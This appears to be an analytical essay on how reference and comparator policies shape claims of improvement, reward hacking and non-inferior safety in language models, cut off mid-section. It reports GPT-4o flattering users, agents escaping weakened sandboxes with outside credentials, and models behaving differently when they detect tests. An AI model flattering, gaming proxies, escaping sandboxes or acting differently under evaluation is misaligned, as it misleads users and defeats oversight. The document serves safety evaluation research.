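# How the choice of reference policy shapes what counts as improvement or reward hacking

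## Background: reference policies, proxy rewards and non-inferiority trials

A reference policy is a fixed language model that developers use as a point of comparison for another model. They use one while training a new model to keep it from changing too much. They often use one again afterwards to decide whether the new model is better or worse than what came before. "Improvement" means little without such a comparison. On one formal account, the same is true of "reward hacking", in which a model's score on some measure of quality rises while its real quality falls.

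When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, clinical researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. A developer who says that a new model is no less safe than the last one is making the same kind of claim.

### From pretrained model to policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Two models with the same most likely answers can still be quite different policies, because they may differ in how often they produce rare answers.

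In *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert describes the usual stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model does little but continue text. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, one pretrained model completed it and then went on to the governor of Florida. Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant. First, the model is shown prompts paired with good responses and learns to reproduce the responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well.

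The score is easy to obtain when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. But nobody can write a formula for "helpful", so developers ask people (or, increasingly, other models) which of two responses is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x,y). The gap between two responses' numbers determines the predicted chance that one will be preferred to the other. A response one point ahead is predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time.

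That number is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also click thumbs-up when the model praises them. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

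According to a news report, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but good results in A/B tests, which try a new version on a small share of users, persuaded the company to release it. Those tests also counted thumbs-up clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to pass them.

### The penalty for leaving the reference

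The standard defence against this kind of drift is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that π generates, and E is the average over both. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of some model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π often produces responses that are rare under the reference. The positive number β sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a penalty on movement away from the reference.

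This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Its probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward/β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of the multiplied values over all responses. Many authors leave it out and write ∝ ("proportional to") instead of the equals sign.

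*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the one best policy. For any one prompt, the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. Real training algorithms only approximate π*.

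An example with two possible responses shows what β does. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the policy can give either a candid response A, which earns reward 0, or a flattering response B, which earns reward 1. The table gives the probability of B under the exact solution for two reference policies, one that flatters 10% of the time and one that flatters 0.1% of the time.

| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) for B | B, if the reference gave it 10% | B, if the reference gave it 0.1% |
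|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45.1% | 0.73% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 85.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 95.7% |

A smaller β moves more probability towards the rewarded response. With β at 0.25 and the 10% reference, a policy that always flattered would receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.58, for a net of 0.42. The exact solution, which flatters 85.8% of the time, nets 0.46, while staying at the reference nets 0.10.

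In each row, the two right-hand columns use the same reward and β and differ only in the reference policy. At β = 0.25, one model flatters most of the time and the other about one time in twenty. If the reference policy had given B a probability of exactly zero, no reward could have raised that probability.

The choice of reference is a design decision, though developers often make it by default. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) observe that practitioners almost always use the initial supervised model, or a smaller "distilled" copy because it is cheaper to train. They also observe that research has concentrated on how to penalise departures from the reference and has hardly considered which model to use as the reference. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models among the 2026 recipes that have dropped the penalty, but their developers still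 need something to compare the finished model with.

### Three jobs of a reference policy

The word "reference" has two meanings here. The training anchor is π_ref in the objective, the policy that the model is penalised for moving away from during training. The comparator is the policy against which someone judges the finished model's results.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the comparator for a later version, Opus 4.8, on 719 matched combinations of a task and the software through which the model works. In 227 of them, Opus 4.6's run was compromised at least once and Opus 4.8's never was. In seven, the reverse was true. This finding is relative to Opus 4.6 and doesn't show which model, if any, served as anchor when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8.

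*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses a reference policy to define what counts as a proxy. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal across the behaviour they have in mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to ease congestion might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a trained policy may find ways of raising average speed that no human driver would try, and higher speeds may then no longer go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call the policy that generates the familiar behaviour the base policy. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and earning less true reward than the base policy did. Without the correlation requirement, a reward that was wrong from the start would also count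 as "hacked". For a reward model, the base policy is the model whose responses people compared when the developer collected the training data.

In that paper, the proxy is sensible under a single policy, training stays close to that same policy, and its true reward is the threshold for hacking. In a company's pipeline, these roles can easily fall to different policies. Suppose a developer is preparing version 5 of a model. The training anchor is version 5's own supervised checkpoint, the reward model was trained on comparisons of version 3's responses, and the comparator is version 4, which customers use today. "Version 5 stays close to the reference" is then a statement about the checkpoint, and it may be true even if version 5 is clearly less safe than version 4. It also doesn't show whether the reward model's scores still mean much for responses unlike version 3's. Anyone who makes a safety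 claim relative to "the reference" has to say which of these policies they mean.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

The claim "no less safe than the last model" compares a model with its predecessor, the comparator, and methods from clinical trials can help test it. An ordinary drug trial is a superiority trial. Researchers start by assuming that the new drug is no better than placebo. This assumption, which they hope to reject, is the null hypothesis. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference between drug and placebo that are compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies above zero, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the drug works.

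The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), cites the international rule that a placebo is generally inappropriate where an available treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. Researchers then give the control group the existing drug instead. They may not expect the new drug to work better, but it might be cheaper or easier to take, so working about as well would be enough.

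A non-inferiority trial reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the researchers have agreed in advance to accept. In symbols, this is C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one, and M is the margin. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T falls below M, the researchers reject the null hypothesis and declare the new drug non-inferior. A drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of being declared non-inferior.

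*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own test of an AI model with the CAP-IT trial, which gave children with pneumonia a lower dose and a shorter course of amoxicillin. The trial's non-inferiority margin was 8 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, and the investigators concluded that the lighter treatment was non-inferior.

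The same reasoning applies to a model's harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it carries out. Here the difference is the new model's rate minus the comparator's, so a positive difference is bad. If the margin is one percentage point, an interval from −0.6 to +0.5 shows non-inferiority. An interval from −0.4 to +1.4 does not, because the loss could still exceed the margin. If the interval lies entirely below zero, the new model is safer. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains a less intuitive result, in which the new model is both worse than the comparator and non-inferior to it. An interval from +0.2 to +0.8 shows this, because it lies entirely above zero but below the agreed margin.

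Showing non-inferiority is different from failing to find a difference. Suppose the old model complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests and the new one with 5 of 100. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from roughly −2 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with a model that complies far more often. Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was small. A developer who treats such a result as evidence of safety benefits from having tested less. The reversed hypothesis removes that advantage, because a small test gives an interval too wide to pass.

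This confusion is common in machine learning. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to use fewer computing resources) performs as well as the original, and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

A non-inferiority trial, unlike a superiority trial, must assume that the existing drug works in that trial. If it didn't, a new drug that did nothing would look just as good. The FDA therefore asks for assay sensitivity, the ability of the trial to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A safety test for models has a similar problem if its harmful requests are so crude that any model refuses them all. Schumi and Wittes also warn of bio-creep, the gradual loss of quality when each drug that passes becomes the control for the next.

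The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly makes no recommendations about safety. The closer precedent for a safety claim is the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It covers "non-inferior safety", meaning that the new treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

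### Where the analogy holds and where it is poor

The non-inferiority test can be applied to models without much trouble. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, formulate it for a candidate model and a reference model that answer the same test items. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) had already used the closely related equivalence design, with human experts as the comparator. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) adopts the trial rule of setting the margin before seeing the data. Beyond the test, the comparison between trials and model evaluation is mostly an analogy, and it is poor in three places.

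Running a badly behaved model in a closed test makes nobody ill, so the ethical reason for leaving out a placebo group mostly disappears. Both models can also face exactly the same requests. But unlike patients sampled from a clinic, test prompts are written by someone, and real users may ask for other things.

Repeated runs of the same tasks are easy to collect, but they can be mistaken for independent observations. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports a non-inferiority test of an AI agent in which six variants ran the same 15 tasks, giving 90 paired runs that are not independent because they share tasks. Four of the six variants failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and more runs of the same tasks could not have added the missing variety.

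The developer also picks the candidate. One training run yields many checkpoints, and testing another costs much less than a clinical trial. Suppose 20 checkpoints are each worse than the comparator by exactly the non-inferiority margin. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

| Trial term | Model term | Quality of the match |
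|---|---|---|
| New drug | Candidate model | Poor: the developer can choose the best-scoring of many checkpoints |
| Existing drug (active control) | Comparator | Good, if the developer can still run the old model |
| Placebo | Model without safety training | Loose, but usually ethical to include |
| Patients | Test requests or tasks | Poor: no one is at risk, and the requests are not a sample of real use |
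| Enrolling more patients | Writing new test requests | Good; re-running old requests is not a substitute |
| Adverse reactions | Harmful-compliance rate | Partial: it covers only the harms in the test |
| Non-inferiority margin | Largest acceptable rise in that rate | Good in form |
| Assay sensitivity | Ability of the test to expose a less safe model | Good |
| Approved drug becomes the next control | Released model becomes the next comparator | Good |

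## Choosing the model to compare against

Early on, researchers tried to define reward hacking formally without a reference policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) called a proxy "unhackable" if, for every pair of policies, the one that earns more proxy reward on average also earns at least as much true reward on average. This definition doesn't require choosing a starting policy or deciding which policy is good enough.

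Almost no proxy meets this condition. Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.3. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward for A and B but gives C 0.31. A policy that answers B 30.5% of the time and A otherwise averages 0.305 on both rewards. A policy that always answers C gets a proxy reward of 0.31 and a true reward of 0.3. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so an error of 0.01 on one response is enough to make the proxy hackable.

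Skalse and colleagues trace the difficulty to linearity. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, and a policy can mix responses in any proportions, so two reward functions nearly always rank some mixtures differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem. If the available policies include some policy and every small adjustment of it, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

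The same paper gives a corrected version of a more hopeful theorem. When the list of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case. In the example, rating C at 0.31 would do no harm if the only policies were "always A", "always B" and "always C", because the proxy ranks those three correctly. But fine-tuning changes probabilities in small steps and can end at almost any mixture, so the finite result is little help to someone training a language model.

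### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up the comparison of all pairs and held everything against one base policy. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average true reward that policy π earns. The correlation that they require of a proxy is then:

ρ = E_base[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) · (R − J(π_base, R)) ] / (σ_R̃ · σ_R) > 0

E_base is an average over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards over the same set. For a chatbot, a situation is a prompt and an action is a response. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which only has to be positive. The proxy can still be very inaccurate for behaviour that the base policy never shows.

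A policy π optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking when

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The proxy is "hackable" if a policy with the highest possible proxy reward earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this threshold on practical grounds, since a designer whose trained policy falls below it might have done better to skip the training and use the base policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It proves that a reward function corrected by its method is not hackable by showing that the best policy for the corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. How useful this guarantee is depends on how good the reference policy was.

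To test the definition, Laidlaw and colleagues took five tasks, chose a natural base policy for each, and trained a new policy on the proxy with no penalty for diverging from the base policy. In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training pushed the true reward below the base policy's. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs (higher is better).

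| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Base policy | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Measures average speed instead of commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the price of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
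| Chatbot | Comes from a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic task, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

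The test shows that the definition covers obvious cases of reward hacking. Earlier researchers had already studied traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing as examples, and the losses are very large. In the traffic task, a base policy ten times worse than ordinary human driving would still have scored about −23, far above −57, so almost any sensible base policy would have given the same result. The chatbot result needs more caution because its "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

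### One trained model, three verdicts

When the loss is smaller, whether the result counts as improvement or reward hacking depends on the choice of base. In this example, the three responses still have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3, but the proxy now rates them 0, 1 and 2. It badly overrates C, so training ends at "always C", with a true reward of 0.3. The table compares this final policy with three different bases.

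| Base policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Base's true reward | Correlation of proxy and true reward | Verdict on "always C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.496 | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.086 | 0.78 | Improvement |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | −1 | The definition does not apply |

The first base answers well about half the time, so training it to "always C" lowers true reward by 0.196. The second base nearly always gives the worthless answer A, so the same change raises true reward by 0.214. If the base gives C a probability of 2%, "always C" is a loss when the probability of B is above 29.4% and a gain when it is below. A developer who starts from a weak base can therefore truthfully report no reward hacking, while another developer with an identical final model has to report it.

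The third base policy might be a later model that has stopped giving answer A. Only B and C are left for the proxy to rank, and it ranks them in the wrong order. Moving to "always C" lowers true reward by 0.35, the biggest loss in the table, yet it doesn't count as hacking because R̃ no longer qualifies as a proxy. This could easily happen to a developer whose models are improving, because a reward model that was good at telling bad answers from decent ones may be useless once the bad answers are gone. A finding of "no reward hacking" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base policy's true reward and how well the proxy correlates with true reward under that policy.

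One objection is that the starting point shouldn't matter. The designer wanted B, the proxy scored C too highly, and the model learned to exploit the error. On this view, "always C" is reward hacking in all three rows, because the model got its score in a way the designer never intended. The tomato task strengthens this objection. If the base policy were a robot that waters nothing, a trained robot that spent all day in the sprinkler, also watering nothing, would get the same true reward. It would not be hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but most people would say it was.

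The definition already includes the designer's intent, because R is whatever the designer wants. The base policy only sets the level R has to fall below for the result to count as hacking. Some such level is necessary. If any shortfall from the ideal counted, a model that learned to write mediocre prose would be reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that people would not usually call it that. Counting the mere possibility that the proxy and R diverge would bring back the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which almost every proxy fails.

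This reply doesn't really address the robot in the sprinkler. Someone investigating a training run has good reason to ask how a model got its score, whatever the baseline, since an exploit that does no harm today may do a lot after more training. But the claim "no less safe than the last model" is about whether users would have been better off with the old one. They can be worse off with the new model even if it hasn't exploited anything, so the designer's intent isn't enough to determine whether the claim is true.

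### Candidate comparators

A developer can compare a finished model against at least six baselines. Suppose a new model carries out 3% of the harmful requests in a test. With the invented but plausible rates below, that result can look like anything from a great success to a failure, depending on the baseline.

| Comparator | Harmful-compliance rate | How the new model's 3% looks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 90% | The problem has almost gone |
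| Pretrained model | 30% | Large improvement |
| Supervised model | 10% | Clear improvement |
| Last release | 5% | Modest improvement |
| Absolute standard | 2% at most | Failure |
| Best release so far | 1.5% | Twice as bad |

A comparison with the pretrained model covers everything the developer did after pretraining, but the pretrained model is a poor baseline for safety. It only continues text, so it may respond to a harmful request with more requests of the same kind. A low rate of harmful compliance may therefore reflect only incompetence, and the rate can change a lot with the wording of the prompt.

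The supervised model is more useful for finding out what reinforcement learning changed. It is the usual training anchor and a natural base policy for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But any fault in the supervised examples is likely to affect the model both before and after reinforcement learning, so the comparison won't reveal it. Customers also never used the supervised model, so beating it doesn't assure them that the product they rely on hasn't got worse.

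The helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no safety training, is the closest thing to a placebo group. If it complies with 90% of the harmful requests and the new model with 3%, the test can evidently distinguish an unsafe model from a safer one. But the gap is so wide that it obscures differences between the safer models. Compared with the helpful-only model, the best earlier release in the table reduced harmful compliance by 98% and the new model by 97%, even though the new model complies with twice as many harmful requests as the earlier release.

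Developers often compare a new model with their last release, which makes sense because that is the model their users are about to lose. Anthropic, for example, ran a new set of multi-turn conversations about elections on both Claude Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses. But this comparison hides whatever was wrong with the last release. If OpenAI had kept its flattering GPT-4o update, a successor that flattered users slightly less would have looked like an improvement.

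An overall comparison can also miss a decline in one area. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, generally performed much like its previous models on prompts about misuse, wellbeing and bias, but it found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) largely fixed them. Comparing the models without system prompts would therefore have shown a decline that mostly disappears when comparing them as deployed on claude.ai.

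Comparing a new model with the best release so far keeps it from looking good merely because its predecessor was bad, but which release is best depends on the measure. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. For honesty, the best model to compare against would therefore have been an earlier one, even if Mythos 5.1 was better in other ways.

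The best score is also partly luck. If five past releases all have a true harmful-compliance rate of 3% and each is tested on its own 1,000 requests, the luckiest will score about 2.4% on average. An equally safe new model will then seem about 0.6 percentage points worse than the "best" release. The developer can avoid this by using old results to pick the best release, then testing it again alongside the new model on fresh requests.

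An absolute standard, such as a promise to stay below 2%, does not depend on any predecessor, but it can hide a decline that stays within the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with that model, gives both an absolute and a relative verdict: the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison shows an increase that the absolute verdict leaves out, but on its own it might lead a reader to think the model dangerous.

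A standard is also of little use unless the developer specifies it in advance. In one Anthropic test of biological risk, expert teams worked on a task with Claude's help, and graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the results without Claude. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that it was unclear what estimate would have crossed the threshold. He wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that this method would identify the decisive model in advance.

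### Rules for choosing an active control

For decades, clinical researchers have had to choose what to compare a treatment against, and regulators have written rules for that choice. The main international guideline on control groups is ICH E10 (2000).

The control drug must have a proven effect. Under ICH E10, well-designed trials must have regularly shown a difference between that kind of drug and placebo, so it isn't enough that doctors prescribe it. The guideline lists depression among the conditions where assay sensitivity is in doubt, because drugs that do work often fail to beat placebo in individual trials. Under the FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials, a company may use a control drug that isn't approved for the disease in question if the evidence for its effect is good enough.

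For a model, the corresponding evidence would be that the comparator does clearly better than a helpful-only model on the requests in the test. Public release is not a substitute for this evidence. The helpful-only model then serves as a check on the test and the comparator, and the safety claim is made against the comparator, which is a more demanding standard.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with limited exceptions. The rule's main purpose is to protect patients in the control group, which has no counterpart for models, but there is also a statistical reason for it. A drug slightly worse than the best treatment is probably still useful, while a drug slightly worse than a weak one may be no better than nothing. For models, this favours comparing against the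 best release so far on each important measure, rather than the most recent release. The choice needs to be made before anyone has seen the new model's results, because a developer who chooses afterwards can nearly always find some predecessor that makes the new model look good.

Researchers can also put a good comparator at a disadvantage. ICH E10 warns about the dose of the control drug, the selection of patients, and the choice and timing of outcomes. Too low a dose of the control drug makes the new drug look better than it is. Researchers would do the same with models if they ran the old one without the system prompt and filters that normally protect it, or with less time to reason, while giving the new one these protections and the full reasoning time.

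Selecting patients unfairly is easier to do by accident. A drug trial might do it by enrolling people whom the control drug has already failed to help. Safety teams do something similar when they test a new model on requests that got past the old one. Suppose the two models each comply with 5% of a large pool of harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model will comply about 100% of the time and the new one about 5%. This looks like a twentyfold improvement, even though the models are equally safe. Such requests are useful for checking that the developer has fixed known faults, but a fair comparison needs requests chosen without looking at either model's answers.

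### Claude Mythos 5.2 against its predecessors

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did much better than Mythos 5 on one safety test but about the same as Opus 5.5. The test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit what an AI agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

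Mythos 5.2's sandbox escape rate of 3.1% is 92% lower than Mythos 5's but almost the same as Opus 5.5's 3.3%. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is fair if "fewer" means fewer than Mythos 5, but a stretch if it means fewer than Opus 5.5. Even with 1,700 independent scenarios for each model, the 95% interval for the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would run from about −1.4 to +1.0 percentage points, which includes zero.

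By the rules for trials, Opus 5.5 is the better comparator for a claim about safety, because Mythos 5 did so badly that a mediocre model could have beaten it. Mythos 5 is still relevant to customers who use it and want to know what an upgrade would change. Anthropic also used different comparators for different subjects. Pogorelec reports that it compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on finding software bugs (89.6% against 81.3%), but compared Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 on how often the safeguards block a request (about 55% less often). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also compares speed against the 5.1 models. Each choice is defensible, but together these comparisons don't show that the new models are better overall than any one model.

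None of the three sandbox figures is for Mythos 5.1, the previous Mythos release. Results from Siren, a test Anthropic described two weeks later, help fill the gap. Siren gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). It has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The task descriptions may stress urgency, but they never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox.

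Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%, a range that Loupia (2026) also gives in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. These rates count only use without reasonable authorisation, so they can't be mixed with the 3.1%, 3.3% and 39% figures. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 was far better than both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. The newer models look less impressive on a broader measure, as they reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

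Siren also shows that the comparison model's set-up matters as much as which model is chosen. The figures above come from models running without the safeguards they have in Anthropic's products. When Anthropic described the sandbox's rules to the models, gave them a way to report flaws and checked their commands before running them, the rate of misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. The very large difference between Mythos 5 and its successors therefore almost disappears when the models have all three protections.

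The models may also differ in how often they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of audits in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, and suspects one more often than Opus 5.5 does, the two could score about the same in a sandbox test and still behave differently in ordinary use.

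## What staying close to the reference does and does not guarantee

The penalty for leaving the reference is meant to stop a model from getting worse during training, whereas a comparator can only show that it got worse afterwards. Suppose a developer trains one new generation, using a single policy as the training anchor, the comparator and the base policy whose responses people rated for the reward model. If the new model stays close to that policy, the mathematics gives fairly good assurance that its average quality won't be much worse, but no such assurance about rare harms.

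### A floor under the true reward

In their Theorem 5.1, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy π satisfies

( J(π, R) − J(π_base, R) ) / σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · [ ( J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃) ) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

The left-hand side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward across the base policy's responses. Inside the square brackets, the gain in proxy reward comes first, in standard deviations of the proxy. The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is ρ, which must be positive. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the χ² divergence is

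χ² = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ] − 1

The χ² divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If π gives some response 100 times as often as the base policy does, that response enters the χ² average with a value of 100, but enters the KL average with only log 100, or about 4.6. If π gives a response that the base policy never gives, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Suppose ρ is 0.9, training raised the proxy by one standard deviation, and χ² is 1. The expression in square brackets is then 1 − √0.19, or about 0.56, and dividing by 0.9 gives a guaranteed gain in true reward of about 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.14. Beyond a χ² of about 5.3 it is negative, so the new model could be worse than the old one. The table gives the guaranteed change in true reward for a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

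| χ² | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.63 | +0.87 |
| 4 | −1.46 | +0.14 | +0.73 |
| 9 | −3.20 | −0.34 | +0.58 |

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that moving from the base policy to a policy π changes the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then Z̃ − ρZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. It has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy, so its mean under π is at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

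The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so at χ² = 1 no policy can achieve a proxy gain of more than one standard deviation, and the best available guarantee is 0.63. This guarantee is cautious, because a policy that reaches the maximum must multiply each response's base probability by 1 + Z̃, which makes its true gain exactly ρ, or 0.9.

The formula must use the correlation under the base policy, because the 1 − ρ² in the proof comes from that correlation. Using a correlation measured on another model's responses can make the formula badly wrong. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the true rewards were 0, 1 and 0.3 and the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 2. The correlation was 0.90 for a model that split its answers almost evenly between A and B. Suppose a developer measures that correlation, then switches to a reference model that answers B half the time and C half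 the time. Moving from this reference to "always C" raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation, and χ² is 1. With the old correlation, the formula would guarantee a true gain of 0.63 standard deviations, but the true reward falls by one standard deviation because the correlation under the new reference is −1.

The theorem gives a much more accurate bound when it is applied to the right base policy. For the first model, moving to "always C" gives a χ² of 49, so the formula limits the loss to 0.40 standard deviations, and the actual loss is just under that.

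To use the theorem, a developer needs true ratings for a sample of the reference's responses, which requires careful human judgement of at least some of them. They also need an estimate of χ², which is hard to get from samples because a few very rare responses can account for most of it. Even for a good model, the theorem may not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, yet the right-hand side never rises above zero.

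### From average closeness to rare harms

Average true reward can rise while a rare harm becomes much more common, unless the true reward penalizes that harm very heavily. A safety claim therefore needs a bound on the harm itself. Suppose the reference produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, a rate of q = 0.0001. How high can the new model's rate, p, be if its divergence from the reference is small?

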